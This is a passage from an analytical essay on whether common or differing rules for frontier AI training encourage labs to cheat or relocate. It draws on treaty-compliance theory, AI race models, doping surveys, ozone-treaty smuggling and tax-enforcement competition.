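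Swapping the two values reverses the result. If a month ahead is worth 0.5 and a month behind subtracts only 0.25, the total gain from cheating rises from 5.85 to 6.64 as trust improves, and a lab that would have obeyed the rule now cheats. Nobody has measured these values for AI developers. They probably differ between companies, and between companies and governments. A start-up that depends on its next funding round may mostly fear falling behind, while a defence ministry may care more about a decisive lead.

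### Deeper rules and stronger temptation

In the worked example, the gain from cheating grows in proportion to the rule, but political scientists who study treaties have argued that it can grow faster. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, start from a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A cap on training compute might sound strict, but it would have no depth if no laboratory had planned to exceed it.

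Their formal example concerns tariffs. Two countries each start with a 100 percent tariff and agree to cut it by the same amount. Both gain if both cut, but each would gain more if only the other did. If one country cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods before cooperation resumes. Each country values a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of the same benefit now.

A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a two-period punishment to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and above 37.19 percent no punishment is enough, even a permanent return to the old tariffs.

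The ceiling exists because the temptation to defect grows faster than the treaty's benefits. At the starting tariff, each government has already chosen the level that suits it best, given what the other is doing. A small cut therefore barely harms it, and it would gain almost nothing by secretly reversing the cut. As the cuts deepen, each government moves further from the tariff it would choose for itself. In a simplified version of the model, which Downs and colleagues give in an appendix, the gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the gain. The benefit from the other side's cut rises roughly in proportion to that cut at first.

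The most a country can lose by cheating is the treaty's benefits in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, that loss adds up to 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ and so on, or 19 times one period's benefit. If a country can gain more than that from a single period of cheating, the treaty can't hold.

The 37.19 percent figure comes from a hypothetical example of two trading countries and doesn't apply to training compute. The general pattern may still apply, since each further restriction on a frontier run is likely to be a greater burden than the one before. A developer might readily give up a marginal experiment but resist giving up its next flagship model. In the tariff model, there is always a later period in which to punish a cheat, which makes the model too optimistic for AI. If a secret run gave its owner a decisive advantage, others might have no later chance to punish it,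 so how quickly inspectors notice a breach matters more than it does in trade.

Downs and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real treaties. They found that many Cold War arms agreements were shallow. SALT II, between the United States and the Soviet Union, let each side increase its number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40 percent, and its limits fitted the programmes both sides already had. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, required much more and had the worst compliance problems. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, argues that the United States failed to detect most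 of Japan's violations.

Trade rules provide similar evidence. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade regime, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the finding against it. When governments agreed on deeper commitments and created the World Trade Organization, they removed that veto and made permission to retaliate nearly automatic. Downs and colleagues infer that countries would not have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement. That inference is reasonable, although a growing interest in open trade could have produced both changes.

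The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder for them to explain. START cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent with no provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. They may well be right, but their whole approach is weak because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. A critic can therefore always call an obeyed treaty shallow after the fact.

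### Honest mistakes and limited capacity

Downs and colleagues were arguing against what they call the managerial school, whose best-known members are the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *On compliance* (1993), the two hold that states tend to keep their agreements and rarely break them on purpose. They attribute most apparent breaches to unclear treaty wording, a lack of staff or money to carry out the treaty, or the time needed to make the required changes.

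Chayes and Chayes use the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as one example. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully complied with a duty to report how much of the chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help, so fining them would have done little good. Chayes and Chayes also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two centuries of American foreign relations and identified only 40 interesting cases in which the United States seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment.

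If this view fits AI, the worked example describes a rare kind of breach, and officials who prepare for deliberate cheating will instead spend their time on people who are confused or overworked. The view fits in part, since the dispute over rented chips in Southeast Asia was largely about what an American rule meant. Incapacity is a weaker excuse for frontier developers, because the few companies that can afford frontier runs can also afford staff to count their chips. The companies' regulators may have a more serious shortage of staff.

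Clearer drafting would prevent many unintentional breaches, but Chayes and Chayes point out that precision also creates loopholes, as it does in tax law. With a precise compute threshold, for instance, a developer knows exactly how much compute it can use without triggering the rule.

They narrow the disagreement by arguing that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, which depends on what is at stake. American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit on highways, because roads remain usable when many people speed a little. Treaties on national security generally need stricter compliance because each party relies heavily on the others. Frontier training would also need strict compliance if one hidden run could give a company or government a decisive lead. In that case, finding that 95 percent of runs obeyed the rules would provide little reassurance.

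The two schools largely agree that states usually comply with treaties, but they disagree about why. Downs and colleagues compare this record to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes few mistakes because it plays easier music. High compliance with shallow treaties, which require little change in behavior, is weak evidence of how states would treat a deep one, and a rule that made laboratories halt or shrink their largest training runs would be deep.

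Both schools also cite the same success. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then began requiring tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that a ship later pumps overboard. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. The managerial school says tankers complied because inspectors could easily see violations. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a tanker without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule made cheating both easier to notice and more expensive, so the case doesn't favor either explanation. It does show that a common rule can achieve high compliance even when complying is expensive.

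### Models of an AI race

Treaties are only an analogy for rules on AI training. Several researchers have modelled competition between AI developers directly, but their models also rest on assumptions rather than data about what developers have done.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams try to build the first powerful AI system, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and a winner that took fewer precautions is more likely to cause a disaster. The danger rises when teams are more hostile to one another, because each then cares more about not losing. It can also rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close can see that cutting corners might decide the race, while a team that doesn't know where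 its rivals stand has less reason to take the risk. A common rule that makes developers publish their progress might therefore intensify the race, although reports on whether rivals are obeying the rule might reduce the fear of being cheated.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that copy whichever strategy has been doing well. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe ones move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers that tie for first share it.

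In a short race where unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the prize arrives 1.5 times as quickly if everyone is unsafe, but each developer keeps its winnings only if it avoids a setback. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety when 1.5 × (1 − risk of a setback) is less than 1, which means a risk above 33 percent. Yet unsafe behaviour spreads through the population whenever the risk is below about 78 percent. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so being unsafe can benefit an individual developer even when it harms the group. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful between those two figures. Above 78 percent developers are careful anyway, and below 33 percent regulation would make them worse off on average.

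The last conclusion should not reassure governments much. The model measures welfare by the racers' average payoff, so harm to the public counts for too little. A 30 percent risk of disaster might be acceptable to the racers but intolerable to everyone else.

The model also illustrates the fourth premise, that sanctions may be too small relative to the prize. In the short race, Han and colleagues give unsafe developers a 50 percent chance of detection in every round, but unsafe behaviour still takes over in the middle zone. Detection does little here because a developer that is caught loses only its payoff for that round. The benefit available in each of the 100 rounds is 4, while the final prize is 10,000. In a long race, the rewards along the way matter more than the prize, and the same kind of detection can keep unsafe developers rare.

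Their payoffs can also separate the two motives for cheating, which are exploiting a safe rival and keeping up with an unsafe one. If the risk of a setback is 60 percent, inside the middle zone, and the prize for a safe winner is 1, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival expects 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6, while a safe one would get 0.5 by sharing. Against an unsafe rival, being unsafe brings 0.3 and being safe brings nothing. Being unsafe therefore gains a developer 0.1 when the rival is safe and 0.3 when the rival is unsafe, so at this level of risk a credible common rule would reduce the temptation to cheat. At a risk of 10 percent the order reverses, and the gain from exploiting a safe rival, 0.85, exceeds the 0.68 gained by keeping up with an unsafe one.

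A more recent model comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND. Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to safety. The winner receives a payoff of A and the loser B. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half.

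A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it accelerates when:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 30 percent chance against a fast one. The left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared risk lowers each country's payoff by 10, both countries accelerate whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title. If the shared risk lowers each payoff by 20, neither country wants to accelerate against a cautious rival. Mutual caution is then stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country will still accelerate if it expects its rival to.

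In the first of these cases, accelerating gains a country 16 − 10, or 6, if its rival is cautious, and the full 16 if its rival is fast, because the fast rival has already created the shared risk. The fear of being left behind is always the stronger motive in this model, so a rule that made each country confident in the other's restraint would always weaken the temptation to break it. This contradicts the argument that common rules encourage cheating, but it depends on the assumption that a second racing country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. If the second added as much risk as the first, the two motives would be equally strong.

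In another version of the model, the countries choose again each round until someone builds AGI. Caution is easier to sustain when its payoff in the meantime is higher than that of acceleration and when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. With the numbers above, a shared risk of 10, and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in any round, each country's payoff from caution has to be about 0.67 higher per round than its payoff from accelerating. At a 50 percent chance, it has to be 6 higher. A common rule that countries obey today could therefore become much harder to sustain as they get closer to AGI, even if its wording and enforcement stayed the same.

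None of these models compares a common rule with a set of differing ones. Their players can't relocate, and the RAND model has no inspector and no way to cheat in secret. The models can help show which motive is stronger, and the later two suggest that the fear is usually stronger when the danger to the racers is large. They can't show how many laboratories would relocate under differing rules, or how many of those would cheat instead under a common one.

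### Doping under a single worldwide code

Elite sport already combines strong rivalry with a common rule against doping, which is easy to hide. The World Anti-Doping Code, in force since 2004, gives most international sports one list of banned substances and a shared set of penalties. Medals depend entirely on relative position, so the argument's first premise holds more firmly in sport than in AI.

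In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Rolf Ulrich, Harrison Pope and colleagues estimated that about 44 percent of athletes at the 2011 world championships in Daegu, South Korea, had doped in the previous year. The margin of error ran from 39 to 48 percent. Only about 0.5 percent of the drug tests at the championships came back positive. Worldwide, between 1 and 2 percent of tests usually do.

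To protect athletes who admitted doping, the survey had each athlete answer either a harmless question or one about doping, depending on a birthday only the athlete knew. Nobody reading a "yes" could tell which question it answered. Suppose a third of athletes get the harmless question and half of those say yes. If 46 percent of all answers are yes, about 17 points come from the harmless question. The other 29 points come from the two thirds who answered about doping, which puts the doping rate at roughly 44 percent.

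Some of the gap between the survey and the tests has ordinary explanations. The survey asked about a whole year, while a test finds only what is detectable that day, and athletes can stop taking a drug before a championship. Some athletes may also have misread the survey instructions or lied. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain the whole difference between 44 percent and 0.5 percent.

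If the athletes who were tested doped at the same rate as those surveyed, a single test caught roughly 1 in 87 dopers. The standard ban for a first serious offence was then two years, so the expected sanction for a doper was about 0.28 months per test, or a little under 3 months for ten tests a year. An athlete who believed that doping was the difference between reaching a final and going out in an early round might easily have accepted that risk.

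The Daegu survey therefore supports the fourth premise: the chance of being caught can stay very low for years under a uniform code. It can't show that uniformity caused the doping. There is no matching survey from before 2004, and no comparison group of similar athletes competing under differing national rules in 2011. Doping was also common long before the Code, most notoriously in East Germany, where the state organised it. The Code may have reduced doping from an even higher level, or it may have made doping more rewarding by holding honest rivals back, and a single survey taken seven years after the rules changed can't distinguish between these possibilities.

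## When differing rules encourage evasion

Differing rules also encourage labs to escape their obligations, because a lab that dislikes one government's requirements can look for a government with less demanding ones. This is called regulatory arbitrage. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, and warns of a "race to the bottom" in which safety suffers.

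People who favour common rules to prevent evasion argue that labs can move their training runs, staff or legal seat abroad, and that moving costs less than complying at home. Governments know this, they say, and loosen their rules to attract or keep labs. If every government had the same rule, neither labs would gain by moving nor governments by loosening.

Even if all of that is true, it doesn't show that differing rules cause rule-breaking. Moving a run abroad avoids a rule without breaking it, and labs can't break a rule their government has repealed. Differing rules lead to evasion when they give someone a reason to lie. A lab might report a run as foreign when half of it took place at home, or a trader might pass off goods that are legal in one country as legal in another. The first example is hypothetical, but there have been many cases of the second under the ozone treaty.

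### How easily a training run can move

A lab can move a training run abroad without moving its engineers, because they can operate a foreign data center remotely. Chinese companies' use of rented chips in Southeast Asia shows that AI work can cross borders on a large scale, although those companies were looking for better hardware, not lighter safety rules.

The main obstacle is size. At the H100 speed used earlier, about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP lasting 90 days needs:

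10^26 ÷ (4.9 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 26,000 chips

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site needs about 37 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Many countries could supply that. A run ten times as large would need 260,000 chips and 370 megawatts, and far fewer places have that much capacity to spare. Building a new site would probably take years. The largest runs are therefore hard to move at short notice, but a lab choosing where to build its next data center can consider the local rules.

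Export licenses are another obstacle. The United States could use its chip controls to stop an American lab from taking its training to some countries, but would have to decide to apply them to its own companies.

A lab's incentive to move its training elsewhere depends on the rule. Current laws mostly require paperwork, which costs little compared with a frontier run, so few labs would move 26,000 chips' worth of work to avoid it. A rule that delayed training by several months or capped its size would give them a much stronger reason to leave. No such rule exists yet, so there are no data on how many labs would go.

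### Rules that follow the product

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters and wherever it trained the model. A lab that wants European customers therefore can't avoid the Act's duties by training in Texas instead of France.

To escape the rule, the lab would have to give up the market or delay its entry. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this choice as part of a sequence. A government sets a rule, and companies comply or evade. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its enforcement abroad, and companies can respond by withdrawing. Their examples are Google and Meta, which left China rather than accept its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple, which held back AI products from Europe. These companies were deciding where to sell, so their choices are weak evidence about where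 labs would train.

Market rules also leave a gap for models that a lab never sells. A lab that uses a powerful model only for its own research may have no EU obligations for it, even if the model helps build a later one that the lab sells.

In the previous section's example of jurisdictions A and B, complying with B's rule would have set its lab back 8 months, so the lab moved to A, which set it back only 5 in total. If B applied its rule to everything sold there and the lab needed B's customers, moving would set it back 11 months, 3 for the move and 8 for complying. The lab would stay in B but cheat, because the expected sanction is equivalent to a delay of only 6 months. A strict market rule can therefore turn avoidance into evasion, just as a strict common rule can.

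Market rules may also make common rules unnecessary. A lab that sells the same model everywhere may already have to meet the strictest regime, so a common rule set at that level would change nothing for it. When the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple switched to them worldwide because separate versions weren't worth making. Scholars call this the Brussels Effect. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that it will work as well for AI, since companies have already kept products out of Europe. It would be weakest for a lab that can prosper in the American or Chinese market alone, or one that works mainly for its own government's military.

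### Whether governments are racing to loosen rules

The United States provides the most prominent evidence for a race to the bottom. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which rescinded several Biden-era measures on AI safety and transparency. Lancieri and colleagues read the order as a possible invitation for companies to move operations to the United States. They also argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and that the French AI company Mistral partly captured EU rule-making.

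These cases show that companies influence rules, but in a race, one government must also loosen its rules to win or keep companies, and another must loosen its own in response. Most American frontier labs were already in the United States, so the order may have been meant to please them or to beat China, and may have had little to do with competing against laxer countries.

Later events don't look much like a race to the bottom either. The EU's duties for the largest models took effect, and California and New York passed laws too. California is home to several leading labs, so if fear of losing them controlled policy, it should have been among the last places to act. But legislators may have limited both state laws mostly to disclosure because they worried about driving companies away. A race to the bottom could consist largely of legislators not daring to propose strict rules, which would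 be very hard to measure.

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to face a trade-off between accepting differences in their rules, which companies can exploit, and insisting on controlling everything within their borders, which splits the market. He thinks this may push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though rivalry will make wider agreement difficult. His argument draws on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing rather than on data about AI training.

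### Mistakes, comparisons and the fear of lighter treatment

Common rules could also reduce breaches among labs that have no intention of moving, partly by preventing mistakes. Fritz and Giardini coded 70 requirements from 11 AI rulebooks, paragraph by paragraph, and found that duties to report AI incidents differ in their deadlines, their required contents and who must receive the reports. For some incidents, a lab could have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York.

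Suppose a lab has a 5 percent chance of mishandling any one report. If it must send three different reports and its errors are independent, it has a 14 percent chance of at least one breach. With one shared report, the chance is 5 percent. Such mistakes take up investigators' time and give a believable excuse to a lab that withheld a report on purpose.

A shared format would also help inspectors notice false reports. Imagine that four labs report their chip-hours and training compute in the same way. Three labs' figures imply that their chips ran at about half of peak speed, but the fourth's imply only a fifth. The fourth lab may run its data centers badly, or it may have left part of the run out of its compute figure, so inspectors would know to check it first. If each lab used its own method, the low figure might only reflect a different way of counting. Governments could get this benefit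 by sharing a reporting form while keeping different limits.

The third benefit is that labs would have less reason to fear that rivals face looser rules. The chemical industry acted on this fear in the 1980s, when the United States was moving to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-damaging gases then common in refrigerators and air conditioners. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that American producers joined the call for international regulation because they didn't want less regulated foreign competitors to undercut them. Companies developing substitutes also expected to sell more of them abroad. A common rule would reassure AI labs in the same way only if they believed that every government would enforce it.

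### What separate rules do better

Several regulators may catch what one misses. If three regulators work independently and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing a false report, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Separate reports also provide a backup. In the incident example, a lab that mishandles a single shared report leaves every authority uninformed, but the chance of mishandling all three separate reports is 1 in 8,000 if the errors are independent. Real errors are less independent, because a disorganised office will probably get several reports wrong.

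This is an argument against having a single inspector, not against a common rule, because national regulators could each check the same requirement. They would lose the advantage of separate checks if they all relied on the same outside auditor or test, since a lab that deceived the auditor or gamed the test would get past every regulator.

Varied rules also let governments learn from each other. Nobody knows yet whether Europe's supervision or California's self-written frameworks will do more to prevent accidents, and a mistake in a worldwide rule would affect every country. Fritz and Giardini reject a universal rulebook partly because countries have different interests and values. They prefer interoperability, which means linking different regimes, and cite a document that matches Singapore's AI testing framework to the American one. They also suggest that governments copy good provisions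 from each other, such as Brazil's precise list of what companies must disclose.

A common rule can allow for learning if the countries bound by it can change it quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already covered. DeSombre explains that the change binds all members, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Members used this power to turn a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs by 1999 into a complete phase-out in developed countries by 1996. The United States and China would probably resist an AI treaty that let other countries outvote them.

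The objection from low coverage, where the rules bind only a small share of the world's frontier training capacity, is harder to answer. Suppose A and B adopt the common 5-month rule that both labs obeyed in the basic version of the earlier example, but a third country, C, stays out and has no rule. If moving to C delays a lab by 3 months, both labs go there and take no precautions. Under the original differing rules, only B's lab would have left, but the common rule also drives out A's lab by raising its delay from 2 months to 5.

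A and B could prevent this by making the rule a condition of selling to their customers. A lab that moved to C would then lose 8 months, 3 for the move and 5 for the rule, so both labs would stay and obey. A club with low coverage therefore needs a market that labs wouldn't give up.

### Smuggling under the ozone treaty's separate deadlines

The Montreal Protocol is a useful case because it first set different deadlines and then a worldwide ban. According to *HFC Smuggling* (Welch, 2017), the world used about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s. Developed countries had until 1996 to end most production and use, and developing countries had until 2010.

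China's CFC production, which was still legal, grew from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that sent undercover investigators to meet CFC traders. In the late 1990s a trader could buy CFC-12, a common refrigerant, for $2 a kilogram in China and sell it for $35 in the EU by claiming it was recycled. A German company called Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs from China over three years with false shipping papers. The scheme failed after a Belgian buyer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders, tested the gas and found it too pure to be recycled.

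Taifun's buyers had trouble spotting the fraud because some CFCs were still legal. As DeSombre points out, inspectors couldn't treat the presence of the gas as a sign of a crime. Smuggling also followed when governments restricted two later groups of refrigerants, and the Environmental Investigation Agency reports that it again began in places that had restricted them first.

Different deadlines for rich and poor countries were only part of the cause. American authorities estimated that smugglers brought 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 into the United States in 1994 and 1995, before the country's production ban took effect. Most of the illegal supply at that time came from Russia, which had the same 1996 deadline as other developed countries but went on to miss it. Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* counted at least seven Russian factories still operating, with a combined capacity of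 52,700 tonnes a year.

DeSombre considers demand in rich countries the most important cause of CFC smuggling. By 1995 the American tax on CFCs had reached $5.35 a pound, and converting a car's air conditioner to another refrigerant cost between $200 and $800. Taxes also encouraged smuggling between developing countries. India taxed CFC imports at 54 percent and Nepal taxed them at 5 percent, so smugglers carried the gas from Nepal into India, sometimes on handcarts. The two countries had the same treaty deadline, which suggests that a common limit won't stop smuggling if national taxes still create a large price difference.

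Enforcement also reduced smuggling while the deadlines still differed. In the United States, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or were convicted between 1998 and mid-2003, and the Environmental Investigation Agency says the prosecutions were an effective deterrent. Treaty members also agreed in 1997 to license imports and exports. Better policing was therefore an alternative to a common deadline, at least in countries that could afford it.

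### Secret production after the worldwide ban

From 2010, the ban on producing CFCs for ordinary uses applied in every country. Reported production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, was already close to zero. Old foam still leaked the gas, but scientists expected the leaks to shrink and the gas's concentration in the air to fall faster.

Instead, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They measured air at remote sites and calculated emissions from a simple balance:

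emissions = change in the amount of gas in the atmosphere + amount destroyed there

Emissions estimated by this method rose from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

A change in air circulation could also have slowed the decline, so Montzka and colleagues ran more detailed models of the atmosphere. They found that circulation might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, which pointed to a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall together with industrial gases carried from eastern Asia. Old foam was an unlikely explanation because its leak rate would have had to double over 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making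 new CFC-11 without reporting it.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that its investigators had found widespread illegal use of the gas by Chinese foam makers the year before.

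China carried out inspections in 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, 10,000 below their 2014–2017 average. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019 and returned to roughly their level before the increase. Enforcement is the most likely reason, although Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production and scientists couldn't trace all the remaining emissions to a source.

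The worldwide ban changed how people cheated. In the 1990s, many smugglers bought gas that was legal where it was made and lied about it at another country's border. After 2010, new CFC-11 for foam had no legal source, so cheats depended on secret production. The ban also made that production easier to recognise, because before 2010 scientists could have attributed a similar rise in emissions to lawful factories in developing countries. About five years still passed between the start of the increase and the publication of the evidence. The ozone layer changes slowly enough for such late detection to be useful, but a frontier training run may last only a few months and leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

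Comparing the two periods can't show whether the worldwide ban increased or reduced the total amount of cheating. Estimates for the 1990s mostly measure CFC-12 smuggled across borders, while those for the 2010s measure CFC-11 emissions. Foam traps much of the gas for years, so actual production must have been larger than the extra emissions. Production estimates for 2013–2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year on average. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from the European industry body EFCTC, puts illegal trade worldwide in the mid-1990s at up to 38,000 tons a year. Compared with that figure, cheating either fell by about a third, at the low end of the later range, or more than doubled, at the high end. This comparison also treats smuggling and secret production as the same thing. Demand for foam, the price of substitutes and the quality of policing also changed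 between the two periods, so even reliable totals would not isolate the effect of the common deadline.

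## Identical rules enforced unequally by governments

The worldwide CFC ban applied to China in the same words as to every other country, but foam makers there could keep using CFCs until Chinese inspectors went looking for them. A common rule sets the same requirements everywhere, but each government still decides how many inspectors to hire, how thoroughly they search and what happens to a firm they catch.

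Some economists argue that identical rules can weaken enforcement. A government that can no longer attract or protect firms by writing a weaker rule can enforce the agreed rule weakly instead, which other governments will find much harder to notice than a change in the law. The argument comes from formal models of taxation and banking, and the evidence for it comes from tax offices, car makers and stock markets, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

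### Harmonized tax rates and fewer audits

*Tax evasion, fiscal competition and economic integration* (Helmuth Cremer and Firouz Gahvari, 2000) models an economic union of two countries where taxpayers can cheat. Each country chooses a tax rate and an audit rate, the share of taxpayers it inspects. If people or capital can move between them, both countries set both rates too low, because each fears losing taxpayers to the other. If they then agree on a common tax rate, each still wants to attract the other's taxpayers and can do so by auditing fewer people, which lowers the tax people actually pay.

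Durán-Cabré, Esteller-Moré and Salvadori, in *Empirical Evidence on Horizontal Competition in Tax Enforcement*, use a simpler version with two regions, in which each tax office tries to maximize its revenue. Residents compare the two tax bills and also value living in their home region. The result is:

share living in region 1 = 1/2 + (bill in region 2 − bill in region 1) ÷ (2 × cost of moving)

In an invented example, 100 households each owe €40,000 in common tax under full enforcement. The cost of moving is €20,000, the amount the most attached household would have to save before it left home. Audits cost nothing.

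| Stage | Average bill in region 1 | Average bill in region 2 | Households in region 1 | Revenue of region 1 | Revenue of region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both enforce fully | €40,000 | €40,000 | 50 | €2.00 million | €2.00 million |
| Region 1 audits less | €30,000 | €40,000 | 75 | €2.25 million | €1.00 million |
| Region 2 responds | €30,000 | €25,000 | 37.5 | €1.13 million | €1.56 million |
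| Neither gains by changing again | €20,000 | €20,000 | 50 | €1.00 million | €1.00 million |

At each step, a region does best by charging a tax bill halfway between the cost of moving and the other region's bill. The process stops when both bills equal the cost of moving. Both regions have kept the agreed tax in law, but each collects half the revenue that tax should bring in.

Raising the common tax to €60,000 would change nothing, because the regions would still end up collecting €20,000. A common tax of €15,000 would survive, since neither region would want to collect less. Weak enforcement therefore undermines deep rules but not shallow ones. The result is this stark only because the example leaves out the tax office's audit costs and the household's costs of hiding wealth.

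Cremer and Gahvari find that when two countries differ, harmonizing only their tax rates can leave both worse off and can bring evasion to a country that had none.

Harmonizing audits as well as rules is difficult because one government can't easily observe or verify how much effort another puts into enforcement. Durán-Cabré and colleagues add that publishing audit rates, as Spain does, wouldn't solve this problem. A low rate may mean that a tax office has become lax, or that it has learned to pick the right people to audit.

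That assumption fits AI very well. An outside government could count the safety evaluations that a foreign regulator carried out, but it would struggle to tell whether the evaluators asked difficult questions. The assumption about movement fits less well. In the earlier example, moving a training run delayed a lab by 3 months, so if two governments shared a 5-month rule, one could attract the other's lab by quietly enforcing less than 2 months of it. But the largest runs are hard to move at short notice, and an American lab is unlikely to move to China, or a Chinese lab to the United States, over a safety test. The tax model therefore gives little reason to expect lax enforcement between those two countries. The model is more relevant to countries that compete to host data centers.

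Enforcement also depends on who pays for inspections. Durán-Cabré and colleagues describe a model by Stöwhase and Traxler in which regions pool their tax revenue. If each region still pays for its own audits, enforcement gets even weaker, because a region bears the full cost of an audit and keeps only part of the money. If the regions also pool audit costs, enforcement improves. An AI agreement would resemble the first case, because all countries would benefit from a well-inspected lab while the host government paid for the inspectors.

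### Inheritance tax audits in Spain

Spain offers something close to a test of the theory, although it moved away from uniform rules rather than toward them. From the mid-1980s, its regions administered the inheritance and gift tax but could not change the rates. Reforms gave them some power over the rates in 1997 and full control in 2002. If the theory is right, regions should have competed through audits while the rules were uniform, and relied on audits less once they could cut the tax openly.

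Durán-Cabré and colleagues collected audit rates for 15 regions from 1987 to 2009. The rates averaged 2 percent of returns and ranged from 0.005 to 20 percent. They estimated how closely each region's rate followed the others', giving nearby regions more weight because people can move there more easily. When the weighted rate of the other regions fell by 1 percent, a region's own rate fell by about 0.7 percent. When they separated the periods before and after the 2002 reform, this figure dropped from 0.83 to 0.57. The 1997 reform made no clear difference.

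This is the best direct evidence that governments switch from one instrument to the other, but it has weaknesses. Regions may have followed each other because their tax offices were copying new methods, and the link was stronger, at 0.97, when the analysis weighted all regions equally regardless of distance. Durán-Cabré and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical tools for separating cause from coincidence were somewhat weak. They did check whether regional politicians were imitating their neighbours to win elections, and found no sign of it.

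Spain's regions competed less over audits, but the average audit rate still declined over the period. The regions also cut the tax itself so far that the closest heirs became almost exempt. Competition had moved from audits, where it was hidden, to the tax itself, where voters could see it. This open competition also led to some dishonesty. In a survey of Spanish tax professionals, 65 percent agreed at least partly that regional differences had led people to fake a change of residence.

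### Common capital rules and lenient central banks

Lax enforcement can spread even if firms don't relocate. Viral Acharya's *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?* (2003) models banks that face the same capital requirements but answer to different central banks. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. The central banks differ in forbearance, which is their willingness to keep a failing bank open.

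Regulators need to set capital requirements and forbearance together, as a simplified example shows. A bank can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 80. Its owners can lose at most the capital they put in. In a strict country, the central bank closes a failed bank and the owners lose all their capital, so any requirement above 30 makes the gamble unattractive. In a lenient country, the central bank rescues it and lets the owners keep half their capital, so the requirement has to exceed 60 to have the same effect.

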